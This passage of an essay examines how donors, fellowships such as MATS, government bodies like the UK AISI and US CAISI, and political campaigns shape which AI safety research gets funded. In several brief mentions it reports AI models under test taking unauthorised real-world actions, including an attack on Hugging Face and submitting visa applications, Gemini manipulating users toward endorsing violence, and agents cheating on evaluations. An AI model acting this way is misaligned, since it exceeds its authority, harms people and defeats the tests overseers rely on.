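If donations double in the year after AI companies list on the stock market, and another book about AI becomes a bestseller that year, the book isn't necessarily the cause. The extra money could come from employees who own shares, and they probably don't need a bestseller to learn that the systems they build could be dangerous. A fairer test of the book's influence would be whether people who own no shares in AI companies also gave more. The listings can't explain the growth in donations that came before them. Good Ventures' fortune came originally from Facebook, and its giving for AI rose while AI systems were improving fast. That progress may have persuaded its founders and advisers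 more than anything they read.

The new donors might fund different topics from those the public cares about. An engineer who has watched a training run go wrong may be more willing than most people to fund research on what a training method guarantees. But the OpenAI Foundation's subjects include AI's effects on young people, biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety, so some of the money will go to threats the public already recognises. Stan also worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' market value.

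### Paying for an audience

Some donors fund videos about AI risk to reach the lay audience directly. The sums are small compared with Coefficient's budget. Rational Animations, one of the most expensive YouTube channels in the field, told Marcus Abramovitch that it had received and spent about $4.4 million in total, roughly 1% of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out what this money buys. GiveWell compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the two wanted a similar measure for AI safety. They started with YouTube because it publishes view counts, and proposed this formula:

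quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience. It equals 1 for a random sample of the world's population and is higher if the viewers are richer, more influential or more likely to work on the problem. Qf, for fidelity, combines how well a video conveys its message with how important that message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite. Dividing the result by the video's cost gives a figure per dollar.

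A commenter on the post applied the unweighted part of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It had 507,000 views, and the commenter assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer minutes

The film won a $20,000 prize from FLI. It drew about 228 viewer minutes per dollar of prize money, whereas Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar of advertising on YouTube or during the Super Bowl buys about eight. But the prize may not have covered Shepherd's costs and time. If the film cost $40,000, the figure falls to 114.

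The weights can change the answer even more. If a donor sets Qa at 4, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 1, the weights multiply to 2 and the film scores 456 per dollar. Another donor, who thinks less of the audience and only half agrees with the message, might choose 2, 0.25 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25 and give the same film a score of 57.

Even the inputs that look objective, such as viewer minutes and costs, were disputed. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, complained that the post had understated his viewer minutes by a factor of ten. With his own figures for minutes and costs, his score rose from 18 to 389 per dollar. Miles calculated that the post had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, partly because it omitted his videos for another channel and greatly overstated his funding. Abramovitch counted unpaid time as a cost, which explains some of the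 gap. A donor who relied on the first version of the ranking could have funded the wrong channel.

A more basic objection is that minutes watched don't measure what viewers go on to do. One commenter compared counting viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the people who avoid malaria. Trazzi gave the example of Siliconversations, a small channel that made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. According to Trazzi, a video on the same theme from the much larger Rational Animations had many more views but produced fewer emails. Trazzi thought Siliconversations did better because its whole video was about sending the email.

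Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wants action, such as a career change, a protest or a letter to the government. He defended viewing minutes as a rough proxy for engagement, and doubted that a video of under a minute had ever led anyone to act. Some campaigners measure changes of opinion, which are closer to action than viewing time is, though most people who change their minds will never give money or write to anyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, which publicises the danger mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveys people after they have seen its material. It reports that on average 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and did not change back.

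The actions that matter most to research may also be too rare for any of these measures to capture. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. He had met most of them at two gathering places in San Francisco, so the sample is weak evidence about viewers in general. But three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, an effect that view counts don't show.

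## How popular work recruits researchers, and who then sets their topics

Someone who enters AI safety at 22 because of a video may work in the field for decades, so recruitment could be popular work's most lasting effect on research. But she usually has to complete a course or fellowship and find a mentor before anyone hires her, and the people who run these programs or mentor her have their own views on what needs studying.

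### First contact

In interviews from the early 2020s, eleven AI safety researchers described how they had entered the field. Three said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had played a large part, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours. Alex Turner was a doctoral student in AI when he read *Superintelligence* in 2017. He taught himself mathematics from a reading guide by MIRI and met people in the field. In 2018 he got an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, and he later changed his research and his supervisor. Stephen Casper switched from biology to machine learning because of the book, and he also interned at the centre.

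The book changed both men's careers, but it probably had less influence on which problems they chose, since both then trained with researchers who already had their own research problems. The sample is also only eleven people, who were not chosen at random. Nobody interviewed readers who worried briefly after finishing *Superintelligence* but stayed in their old jobs.

All eleven researchers knew the effective altruism movement or the related rationalist community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong. There are larger surveys of effective altruism. In the 2024 survey, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. The share for 80,000 Hours was only 3% to 5% in 2014 and 2015, but 24.6% among the most recent recruits. Its share is high partly because it helped to publicise the survey. Without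 the respondents it referred, its overall share falls from 15.8% to 11.5%.

Popular works about AI barely appear in the answers, which is unsurprising because the question was about discovering effective altruism. Of the 111 people who named a book, 30% named William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and 21% named Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, both about charity. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how many people *Superintelligence* brought into AI safety.

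Slightly more direct evidence comes from a 2020 survey of people who worked, or might work, on protecting the long-term future, which includes work on AI risk. Their median age when they first met these ideas was 20, before most people have a speciality that would be hard to leave. In 79 of 217 cases, another person had played some part in the introduction. These cases may hide some of the influence of popular work, because that person may have learned about the ideas from a book.

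All these samples miss people who arrived through ordinary academic work. A doctoral student whose supervisor studies why image classifiers fail may move into AI safety without hearing of effective altruism, and a survey that spreads through the movement's websites and mailing lists is unlikely to reach her. Nobody seems to know how many such people there are. The best-known is Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. Bengio (2026) recounts in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings and changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. He already knew the arguments before the new system persuaded him.

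### Courses and fellowships

The next step is often a course. BlueDot runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours and reports more than 10,000 alumni. It advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as impactful, and some graduates would have found such jobs without the course.

Fellowships are much harder to get into. In MATS, one of the largest, fellows spend about three months on a research project under a mentor from an AI company, a non-profit or a government body. It has trained 446 people in four years. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis from May 2026, reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Pivotal Research, which runs a similar fellowship, typically accepts about 3%.

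At these rates, a popular video that brings in a thousand extra applicants will mostly change who gets in, and will add few new researchers unless there are also more mentors. For winter 2024–25, MATS recruited fewer additional mentors than it had hoped and accepted only 77 fellows.

The number of applicants has grown, though unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for the five most recent cohorts up to summer 2026, with seven duplicates in the last figure. The dip to 1,296 was for the cohort just before that summer, after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller. So the book produced no visible rush to MATS that winter, although applications may have closed before many people had read it. The 70% jump that followed could be partly due to the book, but it could equally be partly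 due to better AI models or the switch that year to a central review of applications.

### How a fellowship narrows the choice of topic

A person who applies to MATS because she is afraid of AI-made pandemics does not simply get to work on pandemics. In the summer 2026 round, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, about one in ten. Language models then graded the rest. For experimental research, by far the most popular option, the formula was:

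score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. The research skills grade is also multiplied by a factor for how well the applicant's experience fits the mentors' projects: 1 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.6 for a distant one.

Suppose two people each earn 80% of the points on every criterion before the multiplier. The one whose experience matches directly scores 80 out of 100. The one from a distant field gets 24 points for research skills instead of 40, and scores 64. The multiplier may be a sensible way to predict who will finish a project in three months, but it also favours people who already work on something close to what the mentors study, which makes it harder for newcomers to bring in new topics.

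This stage cut the number of candidates from 1,991 to 804. The mentors then reviewed those 804 and put 189 of them on their lists, and the 126 offers came from those lists.

Applicants also had to say which tracks interested them, and could choose several, so one person may appear in more than one row here.

| Track, summer 2026 | Applicants who chose it | Of those, offered a place | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
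| Empirical (experiments on AI models) | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

These tracks are all named for kinds of work, not threats, so an applicant has to translate whatever first worried her into one of them.

Many of the hard-to-explain problems are probably in theory, which 31% of applicants chose, more than chose policy and strategy. This is weak evidence of commitment, since ticking a box takes little effort. Still, if popular threats were drawing newcomers away from abstract work, one might expect fewer applicants to choose theory.

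Most fellows get a project they asked for. In MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer (37%) joined the mentor or research group they had ranked first, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 18 joined a group they hadn't ranked, often because they had submitted no ranking. But applicants could only rank what the mentors offered. Pranjal Garg, who has applied for many such posts with little success, writes that applying mainly means reading mentors' pages, "project after project". His December 2026 essay, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, is based on the public project lists of four fellowships. He sees each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter.

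MATS chose some of its mentors for winter 2024–25 based on its advisers' ratings and on whether they would make the research more varied. Among the mentor applicants, 24 worked on interpretability, 18 on overseeing and controlling AI systems, and 14 on evaluations. The advisers could shift that balance, but only by choosing among the people who had applied.

Programme staff sometimes try to change the mix of research topics. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability and to support mentors in AI governance. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* thought this might be too slow, given the "general surge in interest among policymakers" and the founding of the UK's AISI. If the commenter was right, the fellowship was still training people for the field's earlier priorities after public and political attention had moved.

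MATS added a biosecurity track for autumn 2026, named for a threat that is fairly easy to understand. Public fear probably didn't prompt the addition, since most Americans don't count biological weapons among their main concerns.

Applicants also learn to adopt the selectors' priorities. *Lateral workshop applications*, a post about selection for an AI safety workshop, advised rejected applicants to understand the priorities of the field. Someone who follows that advice may first apply because of a fear common among the public, then describe her interests in the field's terms when she reapplies. She may have been persuaded by better arguments, which is partly what a training programme is for.

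By contrast, fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, choose their own projects. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) says that some of that summer's fellows moved into subjects entirely new to them. Mentors still have some influence. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* says that fellows on that track, which is for work other than traditional research, spend their first two weeks exploring which project would be most valuable, with a mentor's input. A public concern probably has a better chance of becoming a project at GovAI than at MATS.

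### From a fellowship to a job

Mentors continue to matter when fellows look for work. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reported an earlier survey of 72 alumni, 63% of whom had met a research collaborator through the programme. People with successful careers are more likely to answer such surveys, so both probably overstate the programme's benefits. Still, they suggest that a fellow's next job often comes through people who know her fellowship project, which gives her a reason to stay on the same topic.

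Job vacancies further limit which topics researchers can choose. The most direct test of whether popular threats set the field's topics would be to sort the AI safety jobs advertised in 2025 and 2026 by subject and compare them with what applicants say first worried them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The nearest substitute is cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list of training programmes for outsiders. Its additions in early November were a research placement at Anthropic for established technical leaders, a fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course for technical people moving into policy. These look like attempts to fill gaps that employers had noticed, but three entries are far too few to show a trend.

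Experienced professionals from other fields find it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 of them, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, operations and communications, described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. This difficulty matters especially for accessible threats, because a lawyer or child psychologist may know more than a machine-learning graduate about how a chatbot harms a teenager.

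Recruits can eventually become the people who set the topics. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations, including Apollo Research, which now supplies mentors to the fellowship. A book that inspired one future founder could therefore change which topics are open to later applicants, perhaps five or ten years after she read it. By then it would be almost impossible to separate the book's influence from that of everything else she had learned.

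### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His post, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He was not a safety researcher, and BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that he was leaving the industry. His departure therefore didn't change the number of safety researchers, and it could affect the field only through other people's reactions.

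Two of Coxon's senior colleagues supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior staff were the most worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The newsletter author Hopkins (2026) writes in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day. A view on X may last a second, and one person can account for several, so certainly far fewer people took in the warning.

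Coxon's post altered no AI system, so any effect it had came from attention alone, but that effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events around the same time. Nolan notes that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had recently taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for ways to slow down automated AI development. A student who applied for a fellowship in October could have been reacting to the post or to any of these events.

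No published figures show whether more people applied to AI safety programmes after the resignation, whether more staff left the AI companies, or whether safety groups hired more people. It may be too early for some of these figures to exist. Most programmes recruit once or twice a year in short windows, and by October many had closed applications for the winter, according to cleverhack. The fellows who started at MATS on 28 September had applied by 7 June, three months before Coxon's post. Courses should show an effect sooner, because they need fewer mentors and can take more people at short notice. BlueDot was still accepting applications in November, so its monthly totals would be worth checking if it released them.

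The evidence on departures consists of individual cases, and the most informative one shows that the order of events can mislead. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, and publicly explained why three days after Coxon's announcement. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that he had left two weeks earlier and had meant to write about it at some point. Coxon's resignation made him publish sooner but had no part in his decision to leave, though the headlines alone might have suggested that it did.

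A month after Coxon's post, Bengio tried to use the attention to recruit researchers. In an open letter on 8 October, he quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race, and told staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He thinks that safety work there does too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He also concedes the main argument for staying, that the companies' staff have far more information and resources than anyone outside. This could be decisive for some research, because a team that studies how a company trains its newest model may be unable to continue the work elsewhere.

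Bengio also employs researchers through LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but that it lacks time and people. With that much money and an existing research plan, LawZero could give a departing researcher a new topic within weeks, but it would choose the topic regardless of which danger had made her leave.

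## How government demand becomes research funding

Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in public money to LawZero for research that few of their voters could have named. Voters worry about something but rarely ask for a particular study, so officials decide what the worry means and who should look into it.

### From a worry to a contract

An issue first has to get enough attention that a minister or president wants to act on it. They then give an agency a task. The agency's staff turn the task into a question that somebody could answer, then hire people or invite proposals, and the topic can shift at every step.

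President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 went through most of these steps. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes it as an attempt to balance growing fears of catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattacks with support for innovation. Trump told security agencies to develop a test of how well AI models can hack, which meant deciding what to measure and what result should count as dangerous. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities. Public fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks may therefore lead existing programmes to fund research on finding software bugs.

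Officials like questions about specific dangers because the answers help them decide what to do. Suppose a minister asks whether a new chatbot makes it easier to produce a nerve agent. Testers can give the same harmless practice tasks to two groups of novices, one with the chatbot and one with only a search engine, and compare how far they get. Researchers call the difference "uplift", and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring it. The test takes months, so the minister will probably still be in office when it ends. She can then press the company to delay the release if the uplift is large, or tell Parliament if it is small.

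Research on what a training method guarantees offers her much less. It might take ten years and end with a proof that no useful guarantee exists, which would interest researchers but leave her with no obvious decision to make.

Companies can also respond quickly to evaluations. The non-profit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, funds FAR.AI's later work on these tests.

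### From Safety to Security in the UK

The UK's institute dates from 2023, a year of public alarm about AI. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. In May, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The government soon chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had recently published an essay in the Financial Times about the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park.

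Public alarm probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. The government announced the money before the statement about extinction, and part of the taskforce's job was to build up Britain's own AI capability. Ministers could also try ChatGPT for themselves.

The institute's founding remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

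Kyle wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. His list left out job loss and misinformation, which come near the top of most surveys of public worries about AI, though people may well expect a government testing body to concentrate on security. Diplomacy may have mattered more than public opinion. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's announcement closely matched the Trump administration's warnings against being risk-averse about AI.

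People disagreed about how much had changed. Hogarth insisted that the focus "from the start has been on security". *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned". I think both had a point, because AISI had been testing for weapons and cyberattacks from its early days, so the new name probably changed little for most of its staff, but someone who wanted to study bias there no longer could. Misalignment stayed in the remit, and Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

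The first grants from the AI Security Institute (AISI) fit the security remit fairly well. The institute's *Grants* describes 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. It also describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers up to £200,000 per project. Applicants refine their proposals with an AISI researcher, and winners usually receive their money after reporting on agreed milestones. Milestones work better for a project that will produce a test than for one that may spend two years looking for a theorem.

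### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after its change of name, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a much larger fund for research on misalignment, with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the official figures for the first round. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 of them, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and passed the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won grants, or fewer than one in 13. If they shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000.

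Much of the winning work addresses problems that are hard to explain. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. The team is testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

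*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four projects Canada chose. In one, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is looking for ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10 million conversations. A tester who runs a million conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if people have 100 million conversations with the model every day, it will fail about ten times a day. Jiang's work could also help with accessible threats, since one of those failures might be bad advice to a suicidal teenager.

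Few voters have asked for research on optimisers or rare-event statistics, and the UK government's official reason for funding it was largely economic. In the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as a remedy. Public unease therefore influenced the decision because the government saw it as an obstacle to economic growth. The argument is a bit optimistic, because people are unlikely to trust a chatbot more after hearing about a new optimiser, though they might if the research eventually made chatbots behave better.

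The security remit was also less restrictive than it sounds. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from "carrying out actions that pose risks to our collective security". Under that wording, almost any good research on misalignment counts as security research.

The main reason was probably who worked at AISI. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government may hire such people to test for dangers that worry ministers, but once hired, they can also argue for research they think is important. Outside experts also advised the Project, including Bengio, whose organisation LawZero won one of the grants.

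In February 2026 the government expected to open a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later wrote in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

This matters because many of the winners came from other subjects, such as economics, mathematics and cognitive science. Myers found that scientists who won targeted NIH grants kept to their new direction, but they could apply to the NIH again. The Canadian alignment grants last one year, with a possible second. An economist who finds no more alignment funding after that may go back to ordinary economics. More than 700 applicants also got nothing in the first round, and some had presumably planned to try again. A single round is not much to base a career on, although the government hasn't abandoned the subject,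 since AISI has its own alignment team.

AISI's own budget is growing. In mid-2026 Founders Pledge thought political support for Britain's AI safety bodies had weakened, and gave $100,000 to a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for polling and publicity to defend them. Pressure on governments then increased after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 24 October the Treasury announced new spending, set out in its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

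| Subject | New money | Main uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological threats | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect threats, wider surveillance, and medical countermeasures |
| Cyberattacks | £130 million | AI tools that defend networks and find vulnerabilities |
| AISI | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI's effects on jobs | £10 million a year | Studying how work will change and how Britain should prepare |

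The package looks more like the priorities of security officials than those of the public. If funding matched public concern, jobs would probably get the most money, and misinformation, which has no budget line of its own, would get much more than biological weapons. The comparison is rough, because much of the money for biological and cyber threats will buy defences rather than AI safety research, and other budgets pay to help unemployed people.

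Government researchers can also influence what politicians worry about. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued before a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. That view is close to the argument for funding alignment research, and it came from the body likely to do or fund that research.

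### Tasks without much money in the United States

The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months after Britain did. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, which has since been renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's evaluations of national security risks focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center also assesses foreign models and looks for hidden backdoors in them. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, all about adoption, security or competition with China.

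CAISI has had many tasks and little money. By December 2025 it was recruiting experts to help with 17 tasks from Trump's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at only $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026 a House committee advanced his bill to write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress must provide the money in a separate spending law.

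A narrow task can still lead to fairly general research. CAISI has studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, and NIST has published work on when the statistics behind an evaluation are valid. Few voters would ask for either, but an agency that has to report whether a model can hack needs to know if its test is reliable.

Trump's June order gave the most important new testing job, developing a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, to other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement.

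Classification makes sense for a test that might reveal how to attack a power station, but it prevents most outside researchers from checking the method or building on it. Later in June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had also received orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI has published findings since then, including an assessment of a Chinese model released that month. But if results on American models stay secret, the public will pay for research that the rest of the field can't use.

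Officials don't always act on evaluation results. CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI played a minor part. This weakens the argument that evaluations guide government action, though it may also be a reason to give the testers more authority.

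In October, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects: defending computer systems and essential infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The advisers can collect existing research in that time but can't wait for much new work.

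Control is the newest of the three subjects for the administration, and the closest to misalignment. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so unintended model behavior had become a demonstrable risk. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and a report is still two or three steps away from a research contract.

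### Elections and campaign money

Some donors try to create government demand directly by funding election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, entered the 2026 midterm campaign with more than $100 million and the aim of discouraging AI regulation. By mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), while AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). One of these groups, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). That included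 $20 million from Anthropic, whose models would be subject to any new rules.

The effect of the spending is unclear. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, in a New York primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In June, Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and found that AI companies were getting very little in return for the millions they spent.

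Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The new Congress hasn't voted on anything yet, so nobody can trace a research grant to the elections or to political donations. The clearest change so far is that opposing regulation has become riskier. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. Hashim attributes Leading the Future's troubles mainly to the rogue AI incidents of the previous few months and to voters who "overwhelmingly want AI regulation". If he is right, public attention contributed more to those troubles than the safety donors' money did.

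Political spending could be a cheap way to fund research. The $48 million that the safety donors had spent is more than three times CAISI's operating budget. If Congress gave CAISI the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks it needs, the extra $85 million a year would add up to more than the donors' total in about seven months. But these donors weren't campaigning specifically for CAISI. Those who spoke to Curi mostly wanted to stop the industry's money from frightening candidates into silence.

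### Narrower research or better access

There is a good case that politics narrows research to security. CAISI looks for "demonstrable risks", but a researcher who studies how a future system might deceive the people training it can't demonstrate the danger until such a system exists. A minister removed bias from AISI's remit without being prompted by any scientific finding. Founders Pledge warns that agencies need to test "for the right risks, not just the obvious ones". The Alignment Project is the best counterexample, but it is one programme, and much of its money came from outside the British government.

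Defenders of government involvement argue that it brings money and access that no donor could provide. They are only partly right about the money, but their case on access is stronger. The extra £120 million (about $161 million) for AISI is far less than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expected to move into AI grants in 2026 alone. But AISI has priority access to leading models, and it works with Britain's defence laboratory and cybersecurity agency, which hold secret information unavailable to charities.

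That access still depends on the companies' goodwill, because testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. An institute has some reason to avoid research that would embarrass companies if they can shut it out.

The European Union went further in August 2026, when its AI Office gained binding powers over the most advanced models. The office's mandate covers manipulation, which Google was the only major company to formally track in its safety framework, so European law required testing for a wider range of dangers. But the office lacked the capacity to design the tests, and Founders Pledge, a private donor, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to another non-profit, Apart Research, to help develop them.

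## How scandals and incidents change research inside AI companies

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers, so a scandal can change what gets studied even if no donor or government gets involved. A company in the news for harming a child can assign staff to the problem the same week. To judge whether a scandal changed research, we need to know what the companies were working on before it.

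### What companies studied before the scandals

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research at six American universities. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias.

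To find the safety papers, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "fairness" and "alignment", then used a language model to remove papers that didn't belong and sort the rest into eight categories. The team divided credit for joint work among institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

The team also searched all the generative AI papers for terms linked to risks in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and flattery. These subjects made up only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. The gap between companies and universities was widest for misinformation, with eight company papers and 53 university papers.

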